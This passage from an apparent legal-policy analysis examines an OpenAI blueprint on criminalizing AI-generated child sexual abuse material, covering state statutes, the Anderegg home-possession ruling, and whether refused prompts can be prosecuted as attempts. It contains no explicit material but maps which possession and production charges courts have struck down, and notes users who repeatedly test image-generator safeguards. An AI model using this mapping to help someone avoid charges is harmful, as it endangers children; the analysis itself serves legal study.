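North Carolina's wording has the opposite weakness. It works for the classmate's case but does little to help a prosecutor who has a lifelike picture of an unknown child and can't tell whether the child exists.

The blueprint recommends covering both kinds of image, in adjacent bullet points, as though one definition could handle them. A better model bill would define them separately. It would cover images of recognizable children however realistic they are, but lifelike images of children who may not exist would also have to be obscene, to keep the law constitutional. A bill in Ohio, described below, comes close to this.

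### How many states already have a law

Most states have already done what the proposal asks, according to figures OpenAI cites. The blueprint refers to a count by Enough Abuse, a group that campaigns against child sexual abuse, which found that 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM as of August 2025. Five states and the District of Columbia did not. More than half of the 45 laws date from 2024 and 2025, which seems inconsistent with the blueprint's complaint that many statutes predate synthetic media.

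Later counts are much lower. In January 2026, Davis reported 28 states, citing MultiState, a government relations firm that tracks state AI laws. In August 2026, D'Andrea wrote that at least 30 states had amended their child pornography statutes by July, citing Orrick's tracker. Lou Tobin of the Ohio Prosecuting Attorneys Association told Ohio legislators the number was 38, according to Loveland Magazine's *Backers urge Ohio lawmakers to pass AI restrictions*. Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) gives a higher total than any of these.

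| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 45, Enough Abuse | August 2025 | States that criminalize AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM |
| 28, MultiState | January 2026 | States that ban creating AI-generated CSAM |
| At least 30, Orrick | July 2026 | States that amended child pornography statutes expressly to reach AI-generated content |
| 48, Ballotpedia | August 2026 | States with any law addressing sexually explicit deepfakes |

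The counts differ mainly because of the word "or" in the first row, not because states repealed fifteen laws between August 2025 and July 2026. Enough Abuse lists a state even if it bans only edited images, which a statute can do without mentioning AI.

MultiState's *Most States Have Enacted Sexual Deepfake Laws* reports that Louisiana and Texas were the first states to add AI-generated content to these statutes, in 2023, and that 12 more did so in 2024. Because this count starts with those additions, it would not include Missouri's 2006 law. If the figure of 28 belongs to the same count, the number of states doubled from 14 to 28 in 2025. MultiState's separate tracker, *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), covers explicit fakes of real individuals and is easily confused with this count.

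Some of the rest comes from how the lists classify laws. Orrick has separate labels for CSAM and intimate images, and none of its three Arizona entries has the CSAM label, even though Arizona's HB 2678 deals with AI-generated explicit pictures of minors. Some lists are also incomplete. WashU Law's table has no entry for Iowa or North Dakota, although both states have changed their laws to cover edited or computer-generated images.

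The lower totals probably miss some states, and the total of 45 includes some with only half of what OpenAI wants. These numbers are little help to a legislator deciding whether a state needs a bill. *The Emerging Danger of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, an undated law article, reports a nationwide survey that found few states with effective laws on AI-generated CSAM. It argues that statutes should cover fully AI-generated images, a much stricter standard than having some law on the subject.

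### Which states have no law

The Change.org petition *Stronger Restrictions on AI-Generated CSAM* (December 2025) lists the five remaining states as Alaska, Colorado, Massachusetts, Ohio and Vermont. A petition is a weak source, but other evidence supports most of the list.

Enough Abuse tells Massachusetts residents that creating deepfake CSAM there is legal, which is true of state law at most. It helped draft two pending bills in the state, S.1174 and S.2633, with advice from parents of exploited children and experts at NCMEC. For both Massachusetts and Vermont, WashU Law lists only changes to the laws on sharing sexual images without consent. Orrick has no entry for Alaska. Ohio's legislature is still considering its bills.

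Colorado's place on the list is doubtful. Its law on unauthorized disclosure of "intimate digital depictions" took effect on August 6, 2025, the same month as the count of 45. Colorado may have stayed on the list because the law's title suggests it is about sharing images without consent.

This also explains how Ballotpedia can count 48 states. Massachusetts and Vermont have laws on explicit deepfakes but haven't changed their CSAM statutes. Ballotpedia's two exceptions are Ohio and New Mexico. New Mexico isn't among the petition's five states, so it seems to have a law on computer-made CSAM but none that Ballotpedia counts as a deepfake law.

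If the petition's list is right, the 45 states with coverage include Maine, where police could not charge the man in the soccer pictures case, and Iowa, where prosecutors say they cannot bring charges over most fully synthetic images. The more important gaps may therefore be in states that the blueprint treats as already covered.

### Maine and Iowa

Maine's legislature had considered a broader ban in 2025. After members raised doubts about its constitutionality, Davis recounts, they passed a weaker bill, LD 1944, which added "morphed images" to the state's revenge porn law and made disseminating them a form of harassment. The law helps victims whose pictures are circulating but doesn't cover a person who makes the images and keeps them.

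The broader proposal returned as LD 524, sponsored by Democratic Representative Amy Kuhn. It would extend the crime of disseminating CSAM to material created or modified with generative AI or machine learning. The Department of Public Safety helped develop the bill, and police chiefs, prosecutors, the attorney general's office and the state coalition against sexual assault supported it. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in the first week of the 2026 session. In mid-January, it was waiting for floor votes.

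The Maine Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers called it "well-intentioned but dangerously overbroad". The association objected that the definition includes AI-made images that "appear to depict" a minor, and so could cover artistic or non-obscene work that exploits no child. It cited *Free Speech Coalition*, which it reads as protecting the graphic manipulation of images.

The association is right about fully synthetic images, but it is wrong, or at least ahead of the courts, about edited ones, which most appeals courts have let the government punish. Maine could have covered the case that prompted the bill by banning altered pictures of identifiable minors, and the constitutional objection would have been much weaker. LD 524 instead uses one broad phrase for both kinds of image, so a challenge to the ban on synthetic images could also endanger the ban on edited ones, which is easier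 to defend.

Davis also raises President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which is meant to override state AI rules. The order is unlikely to affect these definitions because it exempts state child safety laws, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council.

Iowa began with edited images in 2024, when Governor Kim Reynolds signed Senate File 2243. The law makes it a crime to create, adapt or modify a picture of a real child so that the child appears to take part in a sexual act. It does not cover pictures of children who don't exist. According to Ritland, Iowa law generally prohibits those pictures only if somebody gives them to a minor.

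Ritland worked with Representative Helena Hayes, a Republican, on House File 826 to fill that gap. The bill copies the federal obscenity statute. It would ban producing, distributing or receiving obscene visual depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, or possessing them with intent to distribute, even if the minor depicted does not exist. A first offense would be an aggravated misdemeanor, and later ones would be Class D felonies. Offenders would have to register for ten years. Police, courts, accredited schools and public libraries would be exempt.

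That list does not include simple possession. This makes House File 826 narrower than what OpenAI recommends but much easier to defend in court, because it stays within obscenity law and does not cover what people keep at home. However, someone with a large private collection of synthetic images and no sign of an intent to share it would face no state charge.

The Iowa House passed the bill unanimously in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate during the 2026 session. Ritland plans to seek a new version next year. Legislators did pass a law on chatbots that talk to minors, also unanimously. The argument for a state law on AI-generated images is mostly practical, because federal authorities tend to concentrate on larger investigations that cross state lines.

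New definitions would not have removed every obstacle to an investigation in Dubuque County, where high school boys made and shared pictures that put female classmates' faces on AI-generated nude bodies. Sheriff Joe Kennedy says the case was hard to investigate partly because some AI services are based abroad and don't have to obey an Iowa subpoena.

### Ohio

The Ohio Senate passed Senate Bill 393 on May 21, 2026. The Ohio Senate's *Senate Passes Timken, Manning Bill Protecting Children from Sexually Oriented Crimes* (2026) describes the bill mainly as a measure for longer sentences, but the bill's definitions are more careful than those in any of the statutes above. Plowden (2026) sets out these definitions in *S.B. 393 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office.

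The first definition, "artificially generated depiction," covers pictures of an actual person that somebody created or edited with AI or another computer-based method. A reasonable person must believe that the picture shows someone identifiable by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic. The bill adds such pictures of minors to two existing offenses, one about sexual activity and one about nudity. Neither addition depends on the full obscenity test.

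The second definition, "depiction of a purported minor", covers everyone else. It means a picture that a reasonable person would believe shows an actual minor, but that "may or may not depict an actual minor". The bill adds these pictures only to the offense of pandering obscenity.

The photorealistic synthetic image would therefore be a crime in Ohio only if it were obscene. The convincing edit would be a crime whether or not it were obscene, and so would the crude one if viewers could tell who the child was. For a lifelike picture of an unknown child, a prosecutor could go to trial without proving whether the child exists. The jury could also infer that a picture shows a purported minor from how its title or text presents it. This is a good solution to "unrealistic proof standards", if the phrase has its most likely meaning, but the prosecutor would have to prove obscenity instead.

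The nudity offense would matter most in schools, because it would cover fake nudes of classmates that the federal child pornography definition may miss. Under SB 393, making one would be a second-degree felony and possessing one a fifth-degree felony. The bill would also create lesser "sexting" offenses for people under 18, which apply when the offender reasonably believed the other person had agreed to share the image. A teenager who secretly makes a fake nude of a classmate would be unlikely to qualify, and could face the second-degree felony charge.

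The sentencing rules are less well suited to AI. An adult who possesses 100 or more images could receive an additional mandatory five years, and the bill counts each video as 75 images, so two videos would be enough. Senator Jane Timken, one of the sponsors, defends this as making the punishment proportional to the amount of material. But the number of files is less informative about an offender who left an image generator running for an evening than about one who spent years collecting photographs of abuse. North Dakota's rule, which makes possession a more serious felony at 20 images, has the same weakness.

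A second bill, Senate Bill 163, takes a simpler approach. It adds artificially generated images of minors to the existing child pornography laws and requires AI systems to watermark the images and videos they produce, according to the Ohio Senate's *Senate Passes Blessing, Johnson Bill Criminalizing AI Child Pornography*. Like the first, it passed the Senate and went to the House.

On November 9, Trau reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) that legislators were unlikely to approve AI regulations before their December deadline. If these two bills haven't passed by then, their sponsors will have to start again in 2027.

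## The constitutional limit on banning possession

OpenAI wants states to ban possessing AI-generated CSAM as well as producing and distributing it. The First Amendment probably rules out part of that request. On August 25, 2026, in *United States v. Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute a man for keeping obscene, fully synthetic images in his home.

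The blueprint contains nothing about the First Amendment, obscenity or the privacy of the home. OpenAI asks only that a possession ban be consistent with existing CSAM laws. But courts let those laws apply inside the home because the pictures show real children, so a state that extends them unchanged to synthetic pictures loses that justification. OpenAI had time to notice this problem, since the trial judge in *Anderegg* dismissed the possession charge almost fourteen months before the blueprint came out, and a federal court in Florida had followed that reasoning by January 2026.

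### Two Supreme Court cases about private possession

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's Georgia conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. The justices wrote that a state "has no business" dictating what people read or watch when they are alone at home. Georgia had argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity, but the Court rejected that as a reason for banning possession at home.

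*Stanley* protects a person who has obscene material at home, but it did not make obscenity protected speech. The Court has declined to extend that protection to most related conduct, so nobody has a right to sell obscene material, give it away, carry it across state lines or import it, even for private use. In a footnote, the justices also acknowledged that compelling reasons might justify a ban on possessing some other kinds of material.

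The Court found such reasons in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a case about four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents that police found in a man's home. It held that Ohio could ban possession of such pictures even in the home, because the state was trying to protect the children abused to make them, not to control what Osborne thought. The state could reasonably expect that reducing demand would reduce production. The justices also repeated *Ferber*'s point that the pictures are a lasting record of the abuse, and added that abusers use them to persuade other children to take part.

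A fully synthetic image can be obscene, like Stanley's films, and still look just like Osborne's photographs. *Free Speech Coalition* does not on its own determine whether possessing such an image can be banned, because the law at issue there had no obscenity requirement. The judges in *Anderegg* therefore had to decide whether *Osborne*'s reasons still hold when no child took part.

### The case against Steven Anderegg

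*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) gives the facts as prosecutors allege them. In October 2023, Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. The user had told the minor that he made them with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Police traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI, and searched his home and devices.

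Judge Lee refers to hundreds of sexual images of young children. The Independent, citing a court filing, reports more than 13,000 AI-generated images on the devices, many of them abuse images. No jury had considered any of this when the case reached the appeals court, so the judges had to take the indictment as true.

Prosecutors brought four charges:

1. producing obscene depictions of minors
2. distributing them
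3. transferring them to a minor under 16
4. possessing at least one of them

They relied on section 1466A, the federal obscenity statute. They also conceded at oral argument that the images did not depict an actual child and that nobody could link them to one. Because of this concession, *Osborne* did not apply directly, and the court never had to decide who must prove that the child in a picture is real.

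Anderegg claimed a right both to possess and to produce obscene material at home. On February 13, 2025, Judge James Peterson of the federal trial court in western Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge but refused to extend *Stanley* to production. He also left the distribution and transfer charges in place. The government appealed before trial, so the Seventh Circuit had only the possession charge to decide.

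### Why the government's arguments failed

LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces Lee's full opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel. The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply to Anderegg. Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, and prosecutors planned to prove one by showing that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. They argued that this link made the crime more than private possession.

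Lee rejected this argument. The commerce requirement exists to give Congress the power to legislate and has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government had also conceded that, for this charge, it would rely only on Anderegg's possession of the images in his home.

The government also read *Stanley* as a rule about pornography involving adults. This reading has support in *United States v. Williams*, where the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not criminalize the mere possession of "obscene material involving adults". Lee took that sentence as a description of the usual difference between obscenity and child pornography, since the Court cited *Stanley* and *Osborne* together right after it. He reasoned that *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on who was in them. This seems right as a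 reading of *Stanley*, but a court that wanted a different result could rely on the *Williams* sentence.

The government also argued that synthetic images endanger real children, which would bring them within *Osborne*. It gave four reasons, and Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002.

- **Grooming.** Abusers may show synthetic images to children to persuade them to take part in sexual acts. Lee accepted that abusers use obscene images this way, and that realistic ones may be more dangerous than cartoons, but the 2002 decision had ruled this out as a reason for a ban.
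- **Normalization.** Viewing the images may make sex with children seem normal to the viewer. The 2002 decision requires a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the pictures and abuse.
- **The market.** Banning synthetic images might shrink the trade in real ones. The Supreme Court had thought the opposite more plausible, since few pornographers would risk prison for abusing a child if a legal substitute sold as well.
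- **Proof.** Convincing fakes make real pictures harder to prosecute, and investigators may waste time looking for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court had refused to let the government restrict lawful speech to solve its problems of proof.

The second of these reasons leaves room for new evidence, but Lee noted that the government had offered none and had repeated the arguments from its brief in *Free Speech Coalition*. The panel then looked at some research itself, but the results were inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also engaged in "aggravating conduct", either before the offense or at the same time. A 2012 report by the same commission found that most research did not show that viewing such material causes sex offenses when other risk factors are absent. The first finding shows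 at most that the two kinds of conduct often occur together, and neither finding deals specifically with synthetic images.

Finally, the government asked the court to disregard *Free Speech Coalition* because it was 23 years old and came from an earlier era of technology. Lee admitted to "some misgivings" about applying it but held that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

The opinion is weakest where it applies the Supreme Court's 2002 reasoning to section 1466A. The Court rejected those arguments in a case about speech that was not obscene, but the part of section 1466A at issue here covers only obscene images. An interest too weak to justify banning lawful speech might still justify banning possession of unlawful speech. Lee answered that the reasons offered were the same, which is true but does not fully address this objection. A 1971 case he quotes, *United States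 v. Reidel*, provides a better answer. There the Court explained that the right to view obscene material at home does not depend on whether the Constitution protects obscenity. On that view, a ban on home possession needs as strong a justification as a ban on protected speech, so the 2002 reasoning still applies.

### The concurrence and the training-data argument

Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined but the third judge, Pryor, did not. In it, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance on synthetic images if a suitable case arises. He did not say that *Free Speech Coalition* was wrong, but most of what he cited supports that view.

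In 2002, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor expected technology to make bans on real material almost impossible to enforce. Justice Clarence Thomas, who is still on the Court, thought at the time that if defendants could escape conviction because nobody could prove a picture was real, the government might have a compelling interest in restricting "some narrow category" of lawful speech. Lee suggests that this may now be happening. He cites NCMEC's complaint that pictures of nonexistent children use up police time and make real victims harder to identify, and Enough Abuse's warning that offenders may make photographs of real abuse look computer-generated.

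Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers need real abuse images for training, he reasoned, demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones, and *Osborne*'s concern about the market would apply. He said the record was too thin to decide this.

This is the most original argument in the case, but it needs a lot more evidence. Developers who collect billions of pictures from the public web pick up abuse images by accident and pay nobody for them, which differs considerably from the market *Osborne* describes. The argument is stronger against people who deliberately train a model on abuse images. Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, notes that people can adapt image models to generate new pictures of existing victims.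 But such a picture usually shows an identifiable child, so prosecutors can already charge its possession as child pornography without a change in the precedent.

### Phones, storage units and downloads

In *United States v. Yener*, decided in southern Florida on January 21, 2026, the court did not extend the constitutional protection for possession beyond the home. The defendant, who also faced terrorism-related charges, asked the court to dismiss a count of possessing obscene AI-generated images. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the judge followed the trial court's reasoning in *Anderegg* and likewise rejected the government's commerce argument. But the court denied Yener's request because investigators had found the material on him at a diner and in a storage unit, and it declined to treat a phone outside the home as equivalent to a home.

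The result is strange when applied to smartphones, because a person could have a constitutional right to keep a file on a phone at home and commit a federal crime by carrying the phone outside. It is still consistent with *Stanley*, which concerned one man's house at a time when film was too bulky to carry in a pocket. Neither case settles whether the right covers files in cloud storage, which a person might open only at home but which are stored on a company's servers.

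In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit ruled against Seaton for a different reason. Officers searching his computer had found three anime images of sexual acts between minor boys and a woman, and he was convicted of receiving obscene material. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. The opinion is unpublished, so it carries limited weight as precedent. It also conflicts with *Anderegg* less than it first appears to, because *Stanley* did not establish a right to receive obscene material from someone else.

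On March 5, 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, stress that he was convicted over a hand-drawn cartoon of "no real or real looking person". A cartoon is a sympathetic example for the defense but a poor test of the law on AI, because nobody could mistake one for a photograph, so the government's concerns about proof hardly arise.

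### What prosecutors can still charge

Some news coverage described *Anderegg* too broadly. KOTA's *Appeals court delivers unsettling ruling* (2026) introduces it as protecting possession of AI-generated abuse material in general. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the child-protection group PACT, more carefully describes the ruling as covering only possession within the home of images that do not depict a particular child. The table shows how the main cases relate.

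| Conduct | Can prosecutors charge it? |
|---|---|
| Possessing a picture of a real child's abuse, even at home | Yes, under *Osborne* |
| Possessing an edited image of an identifiable child | Yes in most courts, though the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Possessing an obscene synthetic image at home | No, in the Seventh Circuit |
| Possessing an obscene synthetic image elsewhere | Yes, according to the trial court in *Yener* |
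| Producing an obscene synthetic image at home | Yes, according to the trial court in *Anderegg*; the Seventh Circuit did not decide |
| Receiving, importing or distributing an obscene synthetic image | Yes |
| Possessing a synthetic image that is not obscene | Generally no, because of *Free Speech Coalition* |

The protection in the third row is limited because it doesn't cover how a person obtained the image. Downloading an obscene image counts as receiving it, and generating one counts as producing it. Both are federal crimes with a five-year minimum sentence, while simple possession has no minimum. The government therefore lost only the least serious of these charges. A possession charge is most useful when prosecutors cannot prove how or when a file arrived, or when they want a lesser charge to offer in a plea deal.

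In other federal cases from 2026, prosecutors used the charges that remain. In June, a federal jury in Springfield took about 50 minutes to convict a man named Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images, according to the Justice Department (2026). He had used an image generator to depict female celebrities as abused children. In Idaho, prosecutors charged a man named Yeasley, who had computer-generated abuse images on his phone, with importing obscene material. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years, according to the Justice Department (2026).

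Possession charges also remain available when a case involves real child pornography, as it often does. For example, an Iowa man who pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography had also used AI to create nude images of children and coworkers (Justice Department, *Sioux City Man Pleads Guilty to Possessing Child Pornography*, 2026). Kinsley's *The Myth Revisited* (2026), a study of obscenity prosecutions from 2015 to 2025, found that federal authorities now use obscenity charges mainly as additions to child pornography cases. Defendants who have only synthetic images, keep them only at home and never share them are probably rare. But the number of such people may grow as image generators improve, and they are hard to find because no company is in a position to report them when they run the model on a private computer.

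### What the ruling means for state laws

*Anderegg* binds the federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. State courts, even in those three states, do not have to follow a federal appeals court's reading of the Constitution, though they often give it weight. They do have to follow the Supreme Court, which issued both decisions that controlled *Anderegg*. State prosecutors would also have fewer arguments than the Justice Department had. They could not rely on the interstate commerce argument, because a state ban on possession needs no link to interstate commerce, and *Stanley* overturned a conviction under state law.

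The ruling also applies only to Anderegg's situation and does not strike down the federal possession offense. A similar ruling on a state law would leave that law in force for images of real children and for obscene images outside the home.

A state law that bans synthetic images without requiring that they be obscene is at greater legal risk. It conflicts with *Free Speech Coalition* no matter where the defendant keeps the images, so a court could strike down the whole provision.

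North Dakota's possession offense looks the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, since it apparently requires neither obscenity nor realism. Alabama's and Arkansas's realism test is narrower, but it is also vulnerable unless those states require obscenity. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes the ruling as a potential test for Texas's law. An obscenity requirement would help Texas defend its law in most cases, but not against a defendant like Anderegg, whose images the court treated as obscene.

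California's law is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than its phrase "appears to be" suggests. Oswalt (2025) quotes the stated purpose of the 2024 bill, which was to prohibit artificial images "that are obscene". If the courts limit the possession offense to obscene images, its main remaining weakness is that it applies to possession at home. North Carolina's wording is the least vulnerable of those discussed here, as long as courts limit it to images of real people.

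Cases will be harder when the government does not make a concession like the one it made in *Anderegg*. A state can stop requiring prosecutors to prove that a child exists, as OpenAI probably wants. But if the Constitution protects some synthetic images, a defendant can answer that the child does not exist, and a court then has to decide who carries the burden of proof. Federal child pornography law puts that burden on the defendant for lifelike images. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court saw serious constitutional difficulties in making defendants prove that their speech is lawful. It did not decide whether a better-drafted defense would be valid, so a state that copies the federal approach can't be sure that it is constitutional.

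A legislature that defines the two kinds of image separately, as Ohio's SB 393 does, could avoid most of these constitutional problems and still give OpenAI nearly everything it asks for. For obscene images of children who may not exist, it would only have to leave simple possession out of the ban, as Iowa's House File 826 does. Prosecutors could then no longer convict someone for having such synthetic images at home when nobody can show how the images got there. That is a real loss, but under current precedent a state cannot count on winning that case anyway.

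### Whether the Supreme Court should change the rule

Two scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, want the Supreme Court to intervene. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the Court of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated material at this scale and that the reasons for its decision deserve reconsideration. The scale is new, but O'Connor and Thomas described the basic problem at the time, and the majority ruled despite their warnings.

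*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) argues that *Anderegg* shows that the Supreme Court needs to clarify both obscenity and child pornography law. The title suggests a smaller change than overruling *Free Speech Coalition*. The Court could hold that *Stanley*'s exception for the home does not cover obscene depictions of children, real or not. Anderegg would then lose, and films and novels that deal seriously with teenage sexuality would keep their current protection.

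Overruling *Free Speech Coalition* would go much further, since it could let governments ban synthetic images that are not obscene. FIRE, a free-speech group, defends the 2002 decision by arguing that the law the Court struck down was so broad that officials could have used it to censor material that only seemed to depict child pornography. This is a good reason to keep the decision, but it does little to defend *Anderegg*, because a law limited to obscene images already excludes most of the works FIRE worries about. Anyone defending the result in *Anderegg* has to defend *Stanley* and argue that the government should not punish a person for looking at something alone when nobody was hurt in making it.

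The evidence for changing the rule is mixed. The Court's 2002 prediction that substitutes would displace real abuse images can now be tested, because good substitutes exist. Koppenhaver had access to an image generator and still received pictures of real children, which counts against the prediction, though one defendant proves very little. Thomas's concern about proof is more serious. To meet his test, the government would need to show that people with pictures of real abuse are escaping conviction by blaming AI, and that existing law cannot deal with them. In *Anderegg* the government argued that this might happen, an argument the Court had already heard in 2002.

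*Anderegg* may also be a poor case for the Supreme Court to take. The government still has three charges to bring to trial, and it has conceded that no real child was involved, so the case does not directly raise the problem of proof. A conviction for producing synthetic images at home and never sharing them would raise a harder question, because *Stanley* protects watching a film at home, but the Court has never decided whether it also protects making one there on a computer without involving anyone else.

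## The proposal to punish attempts, including prompts

OpenAI's second proposal would let state prosecutors charge a user who asks an AI system for sexual images of a child, even if the system refuses and there is no image to possess or distribute. The blueprint lists attempts to produce CSAM, attempts to solicit it, attempts to upload, distribute or traffic it, and any attempts that involve digital manipulation or synthetic generation.

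The last item, synthetic generation, overlaps with the others because it is a method and they are goals. Someone who types a request for a synthetic image is both trying to produce CSAM and using synthetic generation. The heading above the list includes "Intentional Prompt-Based Attempts", but no item in the list refers to prompts. A state that copied the list into law would leave judges to decide whether typing a prompt counts as an attempt.

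OpenAI argues that deliberate efforts to create CSAM should remain prosecutable "regardless of whether safeguards intervene". It adds that police could then act before any material exists, including against people who repeatedly test safeguards. Fairness is also a good argument for the proposal. If two people type the same words for the same purpose, it would be odd for one to be innocent just because a more careful AI company blocked the image.

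### Intent, a substantial step and impossibility

To prove an attempt under federal law, prosecutors must show that the defendant specifically intended to commit the underlying crime and took a substantial step toward completing it, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Joseph Carpenter* (2025).

The intent requirement is stricter than the one for most completed CSAM offenses, which require only that the person acted knowingly. A user must have wanted the prohibited image, so someone who clumsily worded a request for something innocent did not attempt a crime, even if a filter blocked the request.

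A substantial step is an act that would lead to the crime "in the ordinary and likely course of things". Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, the act must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Opening an account with an image generator is only preparation. But a user who sends a complete request has nothing left to do except wait for the picture, so a single prompt can probably count as a substantial step.

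A defendant might argue that the system always refuses such requests, so the prompt could never have led to a crime. Courts reject this argument, which is known as factual impossibility. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has still attempted theft. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a treatise reporting that all courts agree on this rule, with the example of a drug sale in which the substance turns out not to be the drug. Courts consider the situation as the defendant believed it to be, so a user who did not expect the system to refuse is in the same position as the pickpocket.

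Existing law therefore mostly deals with the refusal already. It is harder to decide what crime the user was trying to commit. A person who wants to do something lawful, but wrongly thinks it is illegal, has not attempted a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of someone with a harmless picture of a child in a bathtub who mistakenly considers it "lascivious". The same reasoning applies to a user who asks for a fully synthetic picture that would not be obscene, since the First Amendment generally protects such a picture. In Iowa, where state law does not cover most synthetic images, a new attempt provision would not cover requests for them either.

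When a request is blocked, the jury also has no image to judge. If the crime requires obscenity, jurors must decide from the prompt whether the image would have been obscene. If it requires an image "virtually indistinguishable" from a real child, as in Alabama, they must decide how realistic the user wanted it to be. Jurors may be able to settle both questions from a long, detailed prompt but neither from a short one. OpenAI's second proposal could therefore create new proof standards of the unrealistic kind that its first proposal is meant to avoid.

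### What attempt laws already cover

Each of the main federal statutes has its own attempt provision. States usually rely on a general attempt law that applies across their criminal codes. The table compares the federal provisions with the general attempt laws of three states.

| Law | What the person must attempt | Punishment for the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Federal section 2251(e) | Using a minor in sexually explicit conduct to make a picture | Same as the completed crime, with a 15-year minimum |
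| Federal section 2252A(b) | Distributing, receiving, possessing or pandering child pornography, among other offenses | Same as the completed crime |
| Federal section 1466A | Producing, distributing, receiving or possessing an obscene depiction of a minor | Same as the completed crime |
| California | A crime, through a direct but unsuccessful act toward committing it | Usually half the prison term |
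| Ohio | A crime, through conduct that would amount to the crime if it succeeded | Usually one degree lower |
| Texas | A crime, through an act that goes beyond mere preparation | One category lower |

Among federal statutes, Section 1466A best fits a refused text prompt because it covers production and does not require the minor to exist. Section 2251(e) rarely fits, since it requires an attempt to use an actual child. Section 2252A is more useful when the user wanted an edited image of a real child, but it has no general offense of producing child pornography, and its production offense for edited images requires intent to distribute them. If the user wanted the image only for private use, prosecutors would have to charge attempted receipt or possession.

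The three state laws don't mention AI, but they don't need to in order to cover attempts made with it. If making a particular image is a crime in Ohio, trying to make it is normally a crime too, and Ohio's statute expressly rules out impossibility as a defense. In such states, OpenAI's proposal would therefore do little except make the law more certain, which would be of some help to a prosecutor bringing the first case of its kind. It would add more in a state that punishes attempts only at listed crimes.

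The proposal could also change the punishment for attempts. A legislature that moved attempts into its CSAM statute might follow Congress and punish a refused request as severely as a finished image. OpenAI does not say whether it wants this. States usually punish attempts less severely than completed crimes, and that approach seems better suited to prompts, especially when the image would not have shown a real person.

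### Asking a person and asking a machine

*Williams* is the leading case on whether the government can punish a request for CSAM. In 2004, Michael Williams offered in an internet chat room to trade pictures of his young daughter, and a Secret Service agent answered. Williams later posted a link to seven pictures of real children. He pleaded guilty but challenged the federal pandering offense as a restriction on speech.

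The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment does not protect offers to provide child pornography or requests to obtain it, whether or not money changes hands. The material does not have to exist, so a person who asks an undercover officer for it is guilty even if the officer has none. Scalia distinguished such requests from advocacy, so a person remains free to argue that child pornography should be legal.

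That reasoning supports OpenAI's proposal, but the opinion is an imperfect fit for prompts. Scalia read "solicits" and the statute's other verbs as referring to a transfer "from one person to another", and an image generator is not a person. The company that runs it is a legal person, but it would be a stretch to say that a user typing into an automated system is asking the company's staff to commit a crime. States should therefore treat prompts as attempts to produce material and reserve solicitation for requests to people.

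Scalia also wrote that the statute does not prohibit knowingly requesting virtual child pornography, although it still covers obscene images. Image generator users nearly always know that the result will be synthetic. *Williams* therefore supports punishing prompts for obscene images, and probably for edited images of real children, but not for every synthetic picture that a broad state definition might cover.

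The blueprint's phrase "attempts to solicit" raises a smaller problem, because solicitation is already an incomplete crime and the phrase would punish attempts to commit it. In his dissent, Justice David Souter complained that the federal statute did much the same by making it a crime to attempt pandering. "A metaphysician could imagine a system like this," he wrote. A state could avoid the problem by banning only solicitation itself.

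*Carpenter* shows that words alone can go far toward proving an attempt. Over several months, Joseph Carpenter exchanged messages with an FBI agent posing as the father of an eight-year-old girl. He asked for sexual pictures of her at least five times, specified what they should show and advised the supposed father on how to abuse her. The agent eventually sent four fake video files, and Carpenter tried to open them.

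At trial, Carpenter's lawyer conceded that he had attempted to receive child pornography but disputed the more serious charge of attempting to use a child to produce it. Carpenter said he had only been responding to the agent's suggestions, and that his messages were fantasy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and the 15-year sentence in December 2025. It held that a jury could infer intent and a substantial step from his persistence and specific instructions, and that he did not need to have communicated with a child.

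Much of this also applies to prompting a machine. A user who gives detailed instructions and keeps asking after a failure looks more like a producer than a passive viewer, and the lack of a result is no defense. In one respect, a prompt is even closer to the completed crime than Carpenter's messages were, because a machine doesn't have to be persuaded to carry out an instruction it accepts.

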